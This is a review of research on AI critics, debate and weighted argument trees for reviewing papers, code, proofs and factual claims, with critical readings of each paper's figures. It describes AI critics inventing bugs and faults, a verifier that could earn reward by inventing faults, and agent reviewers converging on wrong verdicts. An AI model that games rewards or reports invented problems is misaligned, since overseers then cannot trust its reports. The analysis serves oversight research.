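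The sceptics' quotations may also be unreliable. Only 61.6% of the evidence quoted by the full system appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2% for the single sceptic. The researchers attribute the difference to the sceptics combining evidence from several sections and paraphrasing it. That may be right, but the sceptics were told to give a specific quotation and not to invent one, and we can't tell fair paraphrases from inventions by the percentage alone. We would have to compare the 199 failed quotations with the papers. The system could have caught them with an exact-match check like the one Khan and colleagues used in their debates about stories.

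None of the experiments removes the advocate. The three main ablations remove the specialised sceptics, the narrower criticisms or the panel, and other tests remove one sceptic at a time, change the underlying model or add depth. The closest comparison is between one general sceptic with a debate (24.0% precision) and one sceptic without a debate (22.5%). That 1.5-point difference is small, and the two systems differ in other ways, including the panel. DIAGPaper's ablation is better evidence that rebuttals help, though it provides little evidence about invalid criticisms in particular.

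### Precision against an incomplete list

A criticism can be valid even if no reviewer or later paper made it. Liu, Guo and colleagues estimate that a NeurIPS paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight in their data, together raise only 31% of the distinct issues that further reviewers would eventually raise. ToC-Bench has an average of 4.6 limitations per paper, so it probably omits most of the valid ones.

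The researchers analysed 100 unmatched criticisms and considered 27 plausible but unrecorded, and another 40 correct but more specific than the reference limitation. Counting all 67 as valid would raise the system's precision from 40% to about 80%. However, the researchers were grading their own system, and they didn't do the same analysis for the single sceptic. If the same share of its unmatched criticisms were valid, its precision would rise from 22.5% to about 74%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 6.

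The list can also make precision look too high, because a system gets credit when it repeats a human reviewer's mistake. Two independent evaluators audited 100 of the reference limitations, checking whether each one represented its source faithfully and whether the paper's authors had left it unstated, but they did not check whether the reviewer was right.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, without inserting any errors. Instead of using a reference list, they had other models and software assess every definite objection. On the 15 astrophysics papers, single models with a one-sentence prompt and no opponent had between 1% and 9% of their objections judged clearly false. The 13 factual errors in the Tree-of-Concerns analysis are about 8% of that system's output. The papers and standards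 differ too much for a close comparison, but AI reviewers can evidently keep plain errors rare without rebuttals.

Rebuttals would be most useful against mathematical objections. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. An advocate who can only quote the paper will struggle to answer mathematical objections, because that requires redoing the calculation (some systems test objections by running code).

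### Why deeper trees lowered precision

Without the panel, adding one level of narrower criticisms raised precision from 21.4% to 34.6% and more than doubled coverage. The researchers then tried a second level.

| Levels of narrower criticisms | New branches per paper | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.2 | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Two | 14.8 | 37.4% | 22.1% |

These figures imply that the number of criticisms almost doubled while the number of matches barely changed. If the shallower tree produced 100 criticisms and 40 matched, the deeper one produced about 189, of which 42 matched. (This is approximate because coverage counts only the top ten criticisms for each paper.)

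The researchers explain that the models split criticisms that were already specific into smaller or overlapping ones. Suppose a reviewer wrote that a paper needed more ablations, meaning tests that remove one part of a method at a time. The system might turn this into four criticisms, each naming a missing test. All four could be correct, but at most one can match the reviewer's comment, so precision would be at most 25%. The fall in precision shows that the deeper criticisms matched few further limitations on the list, but not that they were more often false. A person reading the output would also have nearly twice as much to get through.

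This result is only weak evidence against Ought's hope that deeper trees would let judges settle more difficult claims. Ought used depth to divide the support for one claim into steps that were easier to judge, whereas Tree-of-Concerns uses it to produce more claims. A narrower criticism starts only after the moderator has accepted its parent, and the parent stays accepted even if the narrower one fails. To test Ought's idea on scientific papers, researchers would have to split a single criticism into parts and use the verdicts on those parts to decide whether it stands.

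### DIAGPaper in the rival evaluation

DIAGPaper had a precision of 51% on valid comments in its own evaluation and 11.7% in *Tree-of-Concerns*. Much of this difference comes from the tests, since GPT-4o alone had a precision of 44% in the first, while a single prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, had 14.4% in the second. The second test counts a match only if a judge, told to answer no when unsure, decides that two criticisms express the same concern. It also excludes anything the authors had acknowledged.

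The version tested was also reduced. It used 20 fixed questions instead of paper-specific ones, and the author model graded each weakness once, with no reply from the reviewer. At least four of the fixed questions asked about missing citations, novelty or writing quality, which ToC-Bench deliberately leaves out, so any criticism that stayed on one of those subjects was bound to count as wrong.

Two people and two models also rated the criticisms directly, and they gave the reduced DIAGPaper 2.7 out of 5 for validity, below the single prompt's 3.2. The incomplete list therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers conclude that DIAGPaper's outputs are "fundamentally weak". That may be true of the version they built, but it left out the exchange in Zou and colleagues' design that let the reviewer answer the rebuttal.

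## Second checks on objections to code and proofs

A critic rewarded for finding errors tends to report some that don't exist. It might describe a crash that can't happen or call a valid proof step invalid. A second check tests each objection before it counts, so that a false one doesn't lead to the rejection of a correct program or proof. The panel in *Tree-of-Concerns* checked criticisms of papers, but it rejected almost none. Objections to code are often easier to test because somebody can run the program.

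The problem appeared in early work on AI critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. It had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one, so some criticisms were bound to be invalid. The same model then estimated how likely each criticism was to be valid and helpful, and reviewers saw up to eight, ranked by this score.

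When a summary contained a deliberate flaw, reviewers with this help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The people who wrote the summaries considered about the same share of both groups' criticisms valid (71% and 73%). But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

### Bugs planted by contractors

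In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. To know when it had found a real bug, they paid contractors to plant some. A contractor added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code and could easily tell which ones mentioned the planted bug.

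Planting a bug in a program gives good ground truth about what a critic misses but much less about what it invents, because planting one bug doesn't show that the rest of the program is sound. For invented bugs, McAleese and colleagues had to rely on contractors' opinions, given on a seven-point scale, about whether a critique contained at least one "fake problem". They asked about nitpicks separately. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about the critique's other qualities.

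Real and doubtful objections appear together in one of the printed examples. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, which would also let through files in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT correctly objected that a similarly named folder would get through. It also objected that opening files in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although nobody had asked for a function that could change files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated its other objections.

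AI critics invented problems and nitpicked much more often than human reviewers did when reviewing bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. CriticGPT did so less than ordinary ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues say the absolute rate is "still quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented problems and nitpicked less than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments, so they acted as the second check. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code.

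People are an imperfect check, however. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. In the same study, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers previously rated flawless. CriticGPT presumably found many real problems, but some of the difference could come from reviewers who believed invented ones.

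Results were less encouraging in a test with a more reliable answer key. Contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one of which passed the hidden tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running any code. Critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly. The critics couldn't find the bugs in these programs, so the contractors had little to check.

### Coverage against invention

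A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search that generates 28 candidate critiques of the same code. The search makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising drafts, and makes it continue with another passage. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

score + *k* × (number of passages criticised)

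The score comes from a model that predicts how highly contractors would rate the critique, and *k* sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With *k* at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. With *k* at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one. The researchers tried four settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five comments.

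The scoring model is a kind of second check, but it scores each critique as a whole, so a critique with four useful comments and one invented bug may still get the best score. McAleese and colleagues also didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting data and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

By late 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in everyday use, and its developers had decided to put precision before recall. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want it to report the findings with the highest value of

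P(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>check</sub> − P(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>

Here *C*<sub>saved</sub> is the loss that a correct finding prevents, *C*<sub>check</sub> is the effort a person spends verifying it, and *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> is the further harm that a wrong one does. Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking the report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The report is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If the bug would take only five minutes to fix later, the report isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

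Giving the reviewer the whole code repository and letting it run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Some objections that look invented may therefore result from giving the critic too little of the program. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but they may sometimes have given in to a wrong comment, as scientists may when revising their papers.

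Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when a checker is used to train a code-writing model than when it is used to advise a person, because they think catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training.

### The verifier's verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a second check into training itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error scores 0. At first, the verifier's reward was *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub>, with

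*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is a mathematician's. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

The mathematician's score shows that a proof is flawed but not where. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and used the grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its own score works as follows:

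- 0 if all the reported faults are invalid;
- 0.5 if only some are invalid, or if all are valid but the analysis has misstatements or the wrong score for the faults it reports;
- 1 otherwise.

The new reward multiplies this score, *R*<sub>meta</sub>, by the other two:

*R*<sub>V</sub> = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

Suppose a mathematician gives 0.5 to a proof that leaves out one easy case but is otherwise sound. The table shows what four correctly formatted analyses would earn if the meta-verifier made no mistakes.

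| Faults the verifier reports | *s*′ | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The missing case and an invented algebra error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented algebra error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A verifier that couldn't find the missing case did best under the old reward by inventing a fault, but it does better under the new one by reporting none. The meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong, because it is told to assess only the objections. Missed faults lower *R*<sub>score</sub> instead, so a verifier that reported no faults in a proof with a fatal error and scored it 1 would get no reward.

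The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. These averages don't measure the share of objections that were valid, since 0.96 could mean that 4% of analyses contained only invented faults or that 8% contained a mix of valid and invented ones. The meta-verifier also produced the quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so part of the improvement could come from faults that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Fresh grades from mathematicians who hadn't seen the meta-verifier's scores would be better evidence.

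Mathematicians initially supplied the grades that the checker learned from. Shao and colleagues later automated the grading. For each new proof, the system generates several analyses and has the meta-verifier assess each reported set of faults several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments support it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no objection passes these checks, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to a mathematician.

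In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. A majority vote helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. If each assessment is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time when the errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when all five share the same misunderstanding. Shared misunderstandings are a danger here because the same model learned both to find faults and to check them.

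The same check applies when the model that writes proofs criticises its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up 24%, so a model that submits a worthless proof but describes its faults correctly still gets a reward of 0.24. If it claims the same proof is perfect, it gets nothing.

Experts who graded the finished system's proofs judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows the whole system can produce correct proofs, but not how much the second check contributed. Checking a proof with software such as Lean is a close equivalent to running code. It can guarantee that the proof is correct, but somebody must first translate the proof into a formal language.

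### Agents told to refute each report

Reports of nonexistent bugs have become a nuisance for maintainers of free software. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a way to filter out false reports before anyone sends them. Agents test the claim that a program has a particular defect, and most of them have instructions to refute it.

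1. **Stage A.** One agent argues that the defect is real and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see the report but not the first agent's reasoning. The report survives only if neither of them can refute it from the code and the case for it is plausible.
2. **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the report and three against. Some know the whole history of the discussion, and others start with little more than the claim.
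3. **Stage C.** An agent tries to demonstrate the defect by running the program. Others reassess how serious it is. They lowered the severity rating in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured.
4. **Stage D.** A model from a different family, such as an OpenAI model if the earlier agents were Anthropic's, reviews a short summary of the report independently.

A report with a strong argument but no demonstration can go on to Stage D, marked as unconfirmed. A person reviews the reports that survive and can overrule the agents.

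Across seven projects, the process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 reports. On the two projects where Agarwal used the finished method from the start, it rejected 25 of 30. The breakdown by stage is only approximate. Stage A rejected about 63% of reports and Stage B about 42% of the rest. Together these account for the full 79%, leaving no rejections for Stages C and D, yet Agarwal attributes about five to Stage D. He assigned rejections to stages by himself afterwards, and the method kept changing during the work.

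Outside maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the findings that survived the filter. This is better evidence of the filter's accuracy than its high rejection rate, since a filter that rejected everything would reach 100%. Nobody measured how many real defects the process discarded, and Agarwal, who ran it alone, did not test it with individual stages removed.

### When the reviewers agree and are wrong

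Before Stage C existed, ten agents in a project that used more than 80 reviewed the same report, and all ten confirmed a security defect that wasn't there. They had assumed that something true of an ordinary message was also true of the altered messages an attacker would send. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the program and ran three test cases, which showed that the defect didn't exist. Agarwal made testing compulsory after this.

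In another project, three agents read the same technical specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A more capable agent from the same family, starting afresh, noticed the mistake. Several agents also reported as a fault something that the writers of a standard had introduced deliberately and explained only in a list of changes between drafts.

Agents can also wrongly agree to reject a report. They unanimously dismissed one real defect because triggering it seemed impractical. The report was kept only because another agent, working on a different task, found a much easier way to trigger the defect. Agarwal suggests automating this check by having an independent agent defend any report that the others unanimously reject.

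He attributes such agreement to what the models share from training. *Adversarial Review* (2026) suggests another cause, pressure to converge during a conversation. In it, a reviewer and a critic worked well together on writing code but did worse than other review methods on a code-review benchmark. Their agreement could look like independent confirmation when one had merely given in to the other. Clearer written constraints improved the results without additional agents.

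Separating the agents can reduce the pressure to converge, and using different model families should reduce shared errors. In one of Agarwal's projects, a model from another family found mistakes in three of 19 proposed fixes that the original family had approved. But reviewers from another family also make errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributes 187 of 1,995 false positives (9.4%) in cross-model review to the reviewer's training. Most of these objections claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody validated it.

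Tests also need checking. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a test to detect whether a program leaked a certain value, but the test calculated the value itself and detected its own copy, so it reported a defect without measuring the program. A simple safeguard would be to run each test on a version of the program known to be sound, where it should find nothing.

The written standard for the C++ programming language can't be run like a program, so Agarwal used two other checks. He gave 587 test programs to several compilers, which translate C++ into instructions for a computer, and looked for disagreements between them. A disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong or the standard is unclear, but someone must then read the standard to decide which. He also treated acceptance by the standards committee as confirmation. This is slower than a test and depends on people's judgment, but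 the committee members wrote the text and know what they intended.

### Financial claims and severe attacks

There is also little to run when the question is about a bank's annual report. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin et al., 2026) describes a system that splits each question into up to eight claims and looks for evidence in the report's prose, tables and charts. It then adds up fixed weights for the kinds of evidence it finds. For a numerical claim, a table counts for 0.55, a calculation 0.30, prose 0.10 and a chart 0.05. The system debates any claim that totals less than 0.75, including a figure that appears in both a table and prose, which totals 0.65.

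One agent drafts the claim, and another lists attacks on it. An attack can concern:

- a wrong number;
- the scope of the claim;
- the wrong financial year or period;
- an unsupported claim about causes;
- a missing citation;
- a chart reading that is more precise than the chart allows.

The attacker grades each attack as low, medium or high in severity. The claim reopens for redrafting only if at least one attack is graded high, and it can reopen at most twice. Otherwise it goes to a final audit, where a language model decides whether the evidence supports the wording.

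No second check tests the attacks themselves. An invented attack with a high grade reopens the claim, while a valid one with a medium grade doesn't. The attacker's grade is probably a poor guide to whether an attack is valid, judging by *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which concerns code. There, reviewers from a different model family gave one of their top two severity labels to 70.0% of their true findings and 54.7% of their false ones. If half of all findings were true, only 56% of those with a severe label would be. (Some of the false ones may be real defects that were already in the code.)

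An invented attack does less damage here than in DeepSeekMath-V2, because it leads to a new draft instead of directly lowering a score that decides the outcome. The final audit then checks the new draft against the evidence. But it relies on the same kind of model judgment as an earlier check on the draft, and Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias would get past both. The only step that resembles execution is a calculator for figures such as annual growth. It can catch bad arithmetic, but if the system has misread a table, the calculator will give a precise but wrong answer.

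Causal claims often don't reach the attacker, because a single supporting passage of prose counts for exactly 0.75 for these claims, just enough to skip the debate. The system therefore seldom applies its attack category for unsupported causal claims to the claims most likely to need it.

On 500 questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank, removing the debate lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 59.2% to 52.4%. It also lowered faithfulness, an AI-scored measure of how well the evidence supports the answers, from 0.889 to 0.770. Removing any other part changed both measures less. But Faria and colleagues didn't compare their debate with one that gives every debated claim the same number of rounds, so the results don't show whether reopening claims only for severe attacks works better than reopening them all.

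## Fact-checking with debates and weighted argument trees

CLAIR-Fin applies its fixed weights only to the evidence for a financial claim, so objections don't count toward the total. Other fact-checking systems give every argument, including rebuttals, a strength between 0 and 1 and use these strengths to calculate the verdict. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, a claim fails if any single step fails. With weighted arguments, strong support can outweigh a weak rebuttal, but several weak rebuttals can also add up to a strong one.

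### Argumentative language models

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a method with three stages:

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim under test. It can also write arguments for and against each of those, which adds a level to the tree.
2. A language model gives each argument a base score, its strength before any replies to it count.
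3. A fixed formula works out the final strengths from the bottom of the tree up. The claim counts as true if it ends above 0.5.

The same tree always produces the same verdict. A person who disagrees with the verdict can find the argument that led to it, change that argument's score or add a reply, and recalculate. Freedman and colleagues present this as the method's advantage, since they report that it is only about as accurate as ordinary prompting.

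The base scores are harder to defend than the formula. In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, scored 0.85. The attacking argument begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like a statement that the model can't check the claim than evidence against a ban. It still scored 0.70, far more than it deserved. The claim passed anyway, with a strength of 0.75.

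### The DF-QuAD rule

The formula, DF-QuAD, comes from *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016). *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes it as one of the most popular rules of its kind, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses it in its main experiments.

The rule first combines all the attacks on a claim, with strengths *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, into a single attacking force:

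*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

It combines the supporting arguments into a force *S* in the same way. A side with no arguments has a force of zero. If *b* is the claim's base score, then

final strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least *A*

final strength = *b* − *b* × (*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger

Under an earlier rule, adding a very weak supporter to an argument that had only strong attackers could abruptly raise the argument's strength. DF-QuAD removes these jumps by using the difference between the combined strength of the supporters and that of the attackers.

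An example from Rago and colleagues shows how strengths pass up a tree. A design team is considering central control of a room's ventilation, and every option and argument has a base score of 0.5. One argument for central control is that it saves energy. Another is that elderly occupants need simpler settings, but this one faces three rebuttals: user controls are fairly simple, elderly people who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is meant for young professionals. Together the rebuttals have a force of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which cuts the argument about elderly occupants from 0.5 to about 0.06. The two supporting arguments then have a combined force of 0.53, and central control ends at 0.77. (Rago and colleagues calculated this with the earlier rule, but DF-QuAD gives the same result here.)

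Adding up the three rebuttals is reasonable because they make different points, but the rule would also add up three versions of the same point.

### Five weak rebuttals

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.8. A rebutter then adds rebuttals of strength 0.3.

| Rebuttals | Attacking force, *A* | Claim's final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | True |
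| 3 | 0.66 | 0.57 | True |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.52 | True |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | False |

If the five rebuttals restate one point, repetition alone has reversed the verdict, which is a false negative when the claim is true. The rule treats support and attack alike, so five weak supporting arguments of 0.3 each would also outweigh a rebuttal of 0.8 and lift the claim to 0.52.

The cause is the formula for *A*, which also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. If five independent objections each had a 30% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 83%. Five wordings of the same objection are either all decisive or all not, so the chance remains 30%.

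Giving weak rebuttals lower scores only delays the reversal. If each rebuttal scores 0.1, the reversal takes 16 rebuttals instead of five, and a language model can write 16 in seconds.

### Controls on repetition

The simplest control is to group rebuttals that make the same point and keep only the strongest in each group. The five restatements then count once, and the claim returns to 0.75. Freedman and colleagues mention that a system could decide how many arguments to generate by checking how original each new one is, which would stop some duplicates before they entered the tree. Comparing wording isn't enough, because two rebuttals can share most of their words and make different points, or share none and rely on the same newspaper article. If the system merges separate objections, a false claim may survive.

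Many rebuttals overlap only partly, so a system could also score their independence. One illustrative method counts the strongest rebuttal in full and multiplies the strength of each later one by *w*, the share of it that is new. For the five rebuttals,

*A* = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3*w*)⁴

At *w* = 0, this is the force of a single rebuttal, and at *w* = 1 it is the original DF-QuAD result. At *w* = 0.5, the claim ends at 0.58. The verdict reverses only if *w* is above about 0.9, so a rough estimate is enough to avoid the error in this example. Someone still has to make that estimate, and Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether human judges can recognise independent evidence.

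Neither control helps if the five rebuttals are different but all false, so the system has to check each rebuttal's facts before giving it a weight. Otherwise, a score of 0.3 could mean that the rebuttal is true but barely relevant, or highly relevant but probably false. Giving zero to any rebuttal that fails the check would separate these cases. A rebuttal like the one about Kepler would also get zero, because it states no fact against the claim.

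A tree allows a kind of test because replies can attack rebuttals. But a reply to one copy of a rebuttal doesn't affect the others. If a reply reduced one of the five restatements to zero, the remaining four would still lower the claim to 0.52. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates before testing, so that one successful reply is enough to defeat the point.

### ART's tournament

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DF-QuAD formula but changes the strengths that go into it. One model writes the arguments on both sides and is told it may answer "N/A" if it can't find a valid and convincing argument, so it doesn't have to invent a rebuttal. However, the prompt for supporting arguments explains "valid and convincing" as a non-zero chance that the claim is true, which excludes almost nothing.

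A judge model gives each argument an initial strength, then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the stronger or declares a tie. ART turns the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. It gives each argument a score *θ* such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *θ*ᵢ / (*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ)

The scores of all arguments under a claim add up to 1. In the main version of ART, an argument's new strength is the average of its initial strength and its *θ*.

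If the judge prefers the supporting argument every time in the example with five rebuttals, the supporter has a *θ* of 1 and rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while each rebuttal has a *θ* of 0 and falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The claim ends at 0.88 with one rebuttal, 0.76 with three and 0.67 with five. Reversing the verdict now takes 15 rebuttals.

If the judge prefers just one of the five rebuttals, however, that rebuttal receives nearly all of the Bradley–Terry score because it has never lost. The supporter's strength falls to about 0.4, even though it won four of its five comparisons, and the claim ends at about 0.29, lower than under plain DF-QuAD. Five versions of a rebuttal give the judge five chances to make this mistake. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly preferring each version, at least one would win 41% of the time.

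Wadhwa and colleagues argue that comparisons account for overlap between arguments, but ART compares only arguments on opposite sides. The judge never sees two rebuttals together, so it can't detect when they are the same.

### How accurate the weighted trees were

The main ART experiments used one argument on each side, so the judge made a single comparison. The winner of that comparison ends with a strength of at least 0.5 and the loser with at most 0.5. If the claim starts at 0.5, as it seems to in the paper's worked example, the comparison decides the verdict, and the initial strengths matter only if there is a tie.

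Wadhwa and colleagues tested the system on medical exam answers, general-knowledge claims that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA), and claims that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). About half the claims in each set were true. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B as the only model.

| Method | Medical | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
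| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Argumentative language model | 67.7% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| ART, one argument per side | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| ART, two arguments per side | 67.4% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| ART, two levels | 56.0% | 58.2% | 63.0% |

ART did better than the argumentative language model, but asking the model directly was more accurate than either. The paper claims that ART outperforms direct questioning, based mostly on experiments in which a smaller model wrote the arguments and the 70B model judged them. In those comparisons, the smaller model also answered the direct questions. Direct answers from the 70B judge would have been more accurate than ART on all three sets.

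When four smaller models judged their own arguments, ART averaged 59.4% across the three sets, compared with 59.2% for direct questions and 62.4% for step-by-step reasoning. Trees may still be worth using for their explanations, but these experiments provide no evidence that weighing arguments helps a model recognise true claims.

Adding a second level made ART much worse. The argumentative language model did not suffer in this way, scoring between 67% and 75% with two levels, so ART's comparisons between arguments are probably responsible. Suppose all arguments start at 0.8 and the judge prefers the supporter to the attacker. The supporter rises to 0.9 and the attacker falls to 0.4. If the judge then favours a rebuttal of the supporter and a defence of the attacker, the supporter falls to 0.45 and the attacker rises to 0.70. The claim loses because two doubtful comparisons lower in the tree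 outweigh the one that bore directly on it.

### DebateCV

The arguments in ART come from the model's memory, so the judge has no documents to check a rebuttal against. *Debating Truth* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes DebateCV, a system that gives both debaters the same evidence. One must defend the claim and the other must attack it. After each round, a moderator model summarises what is new and decides whether to continue. It is instructed to stop if the debaters are only repeating themselves, which limits repetition without assigning weights.

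The moderator can choose from four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Either of the last two can be the correct verdict. In a debate about whether an Australian state premier had sold water rights to China, both debaters stretched the evidence, and the moderator correctly found that the evidence did not settle the claim.

But untrained moderators chose these neutral verdicts too often. He and colleagues measured how often a moderator gave each one to claims that didn't deserve it. Using the small model Llama 3.1 8B and evidence from an automatic search, they found:

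| | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 2.0% | 1.5% |

He and colleagues suggest that the moderator tends to agree with both debaters to avoid contradicting either. The rules also guarantee disagreement, even when the evidence is clear. In a debate over the claim that the Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, the opposing debater argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, the 27th. The moderator rejected this argument, but a less careful one might have reported conflicting evidence.

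He et al. trained the moderator in two stages, using debates about claims that human fact-checkers had settled. It first learned from debates it had judged correctly. For the debates it had got wrong, another model, the corrector, received the right verdict and wrote a justification for it. The moderator then learned to prefer the corrected response to its own. The tests covered 500 further claims.

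| Llama 3.1 8B | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate, untrained | 61.4% | 45.6% | 25.8% |
| No debate, trained | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate, untrained | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Debate, first stage of training | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Debate, both stages | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

Training improved accuracy much more than debating did. With retrieved evidence, the trained moderator was 18.6 points more accurate than the untrained one, but only 1.8 points more accurate than a model trained without debates. Even this small advantage may not come from the debate format, because the debaters ran on GPT-4o mini, a different and probably stronger model than the moderator. With GPT-4o as the moderator and no training, debate scored 57.4%, and a version in which two models cooperated scored 57.0%.

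The corrected debates added 4.8 points with retrieved evidence, but 18.2 points when nobody had any evidence. Much of what the moderator learned at this stage was therefore probably which verdict to give when in doubt, rather than how to weigh a rebuttal. He et al. don't report how many truly neutral claims the trained moderator still recognised, so the fall in neutral verdicts could reflect better judgment or just greater willingness to commit.

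The corrector had to explain how the debate led to the right verdict, even if neither debater had made a good argument for it. Someone should also have checked whether its explanations followed from the debate. Without that check, the moderator may have learned from some plausible but unsound reasoning.

### ED2D and evidence found during the debate

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ED2D, a system that brings in evidence during the debate. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue over a claim, one that it is true and the other that it is false. After opening statements and rebuttals, the system picks up to five important names or concepts from the claim and searches Wikipedia for them. A model labels each retrieved passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and the teams use the passages in a free debate before their closing statements.

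In ED2D, a panel of judges scores both teams on factuality, sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The two scores on each measure must add up to seven, which rules out a tie. This prevents the system from defaulting to a neutral verdict, but it also forces a choice between the two sides when the evidence is inadequate.

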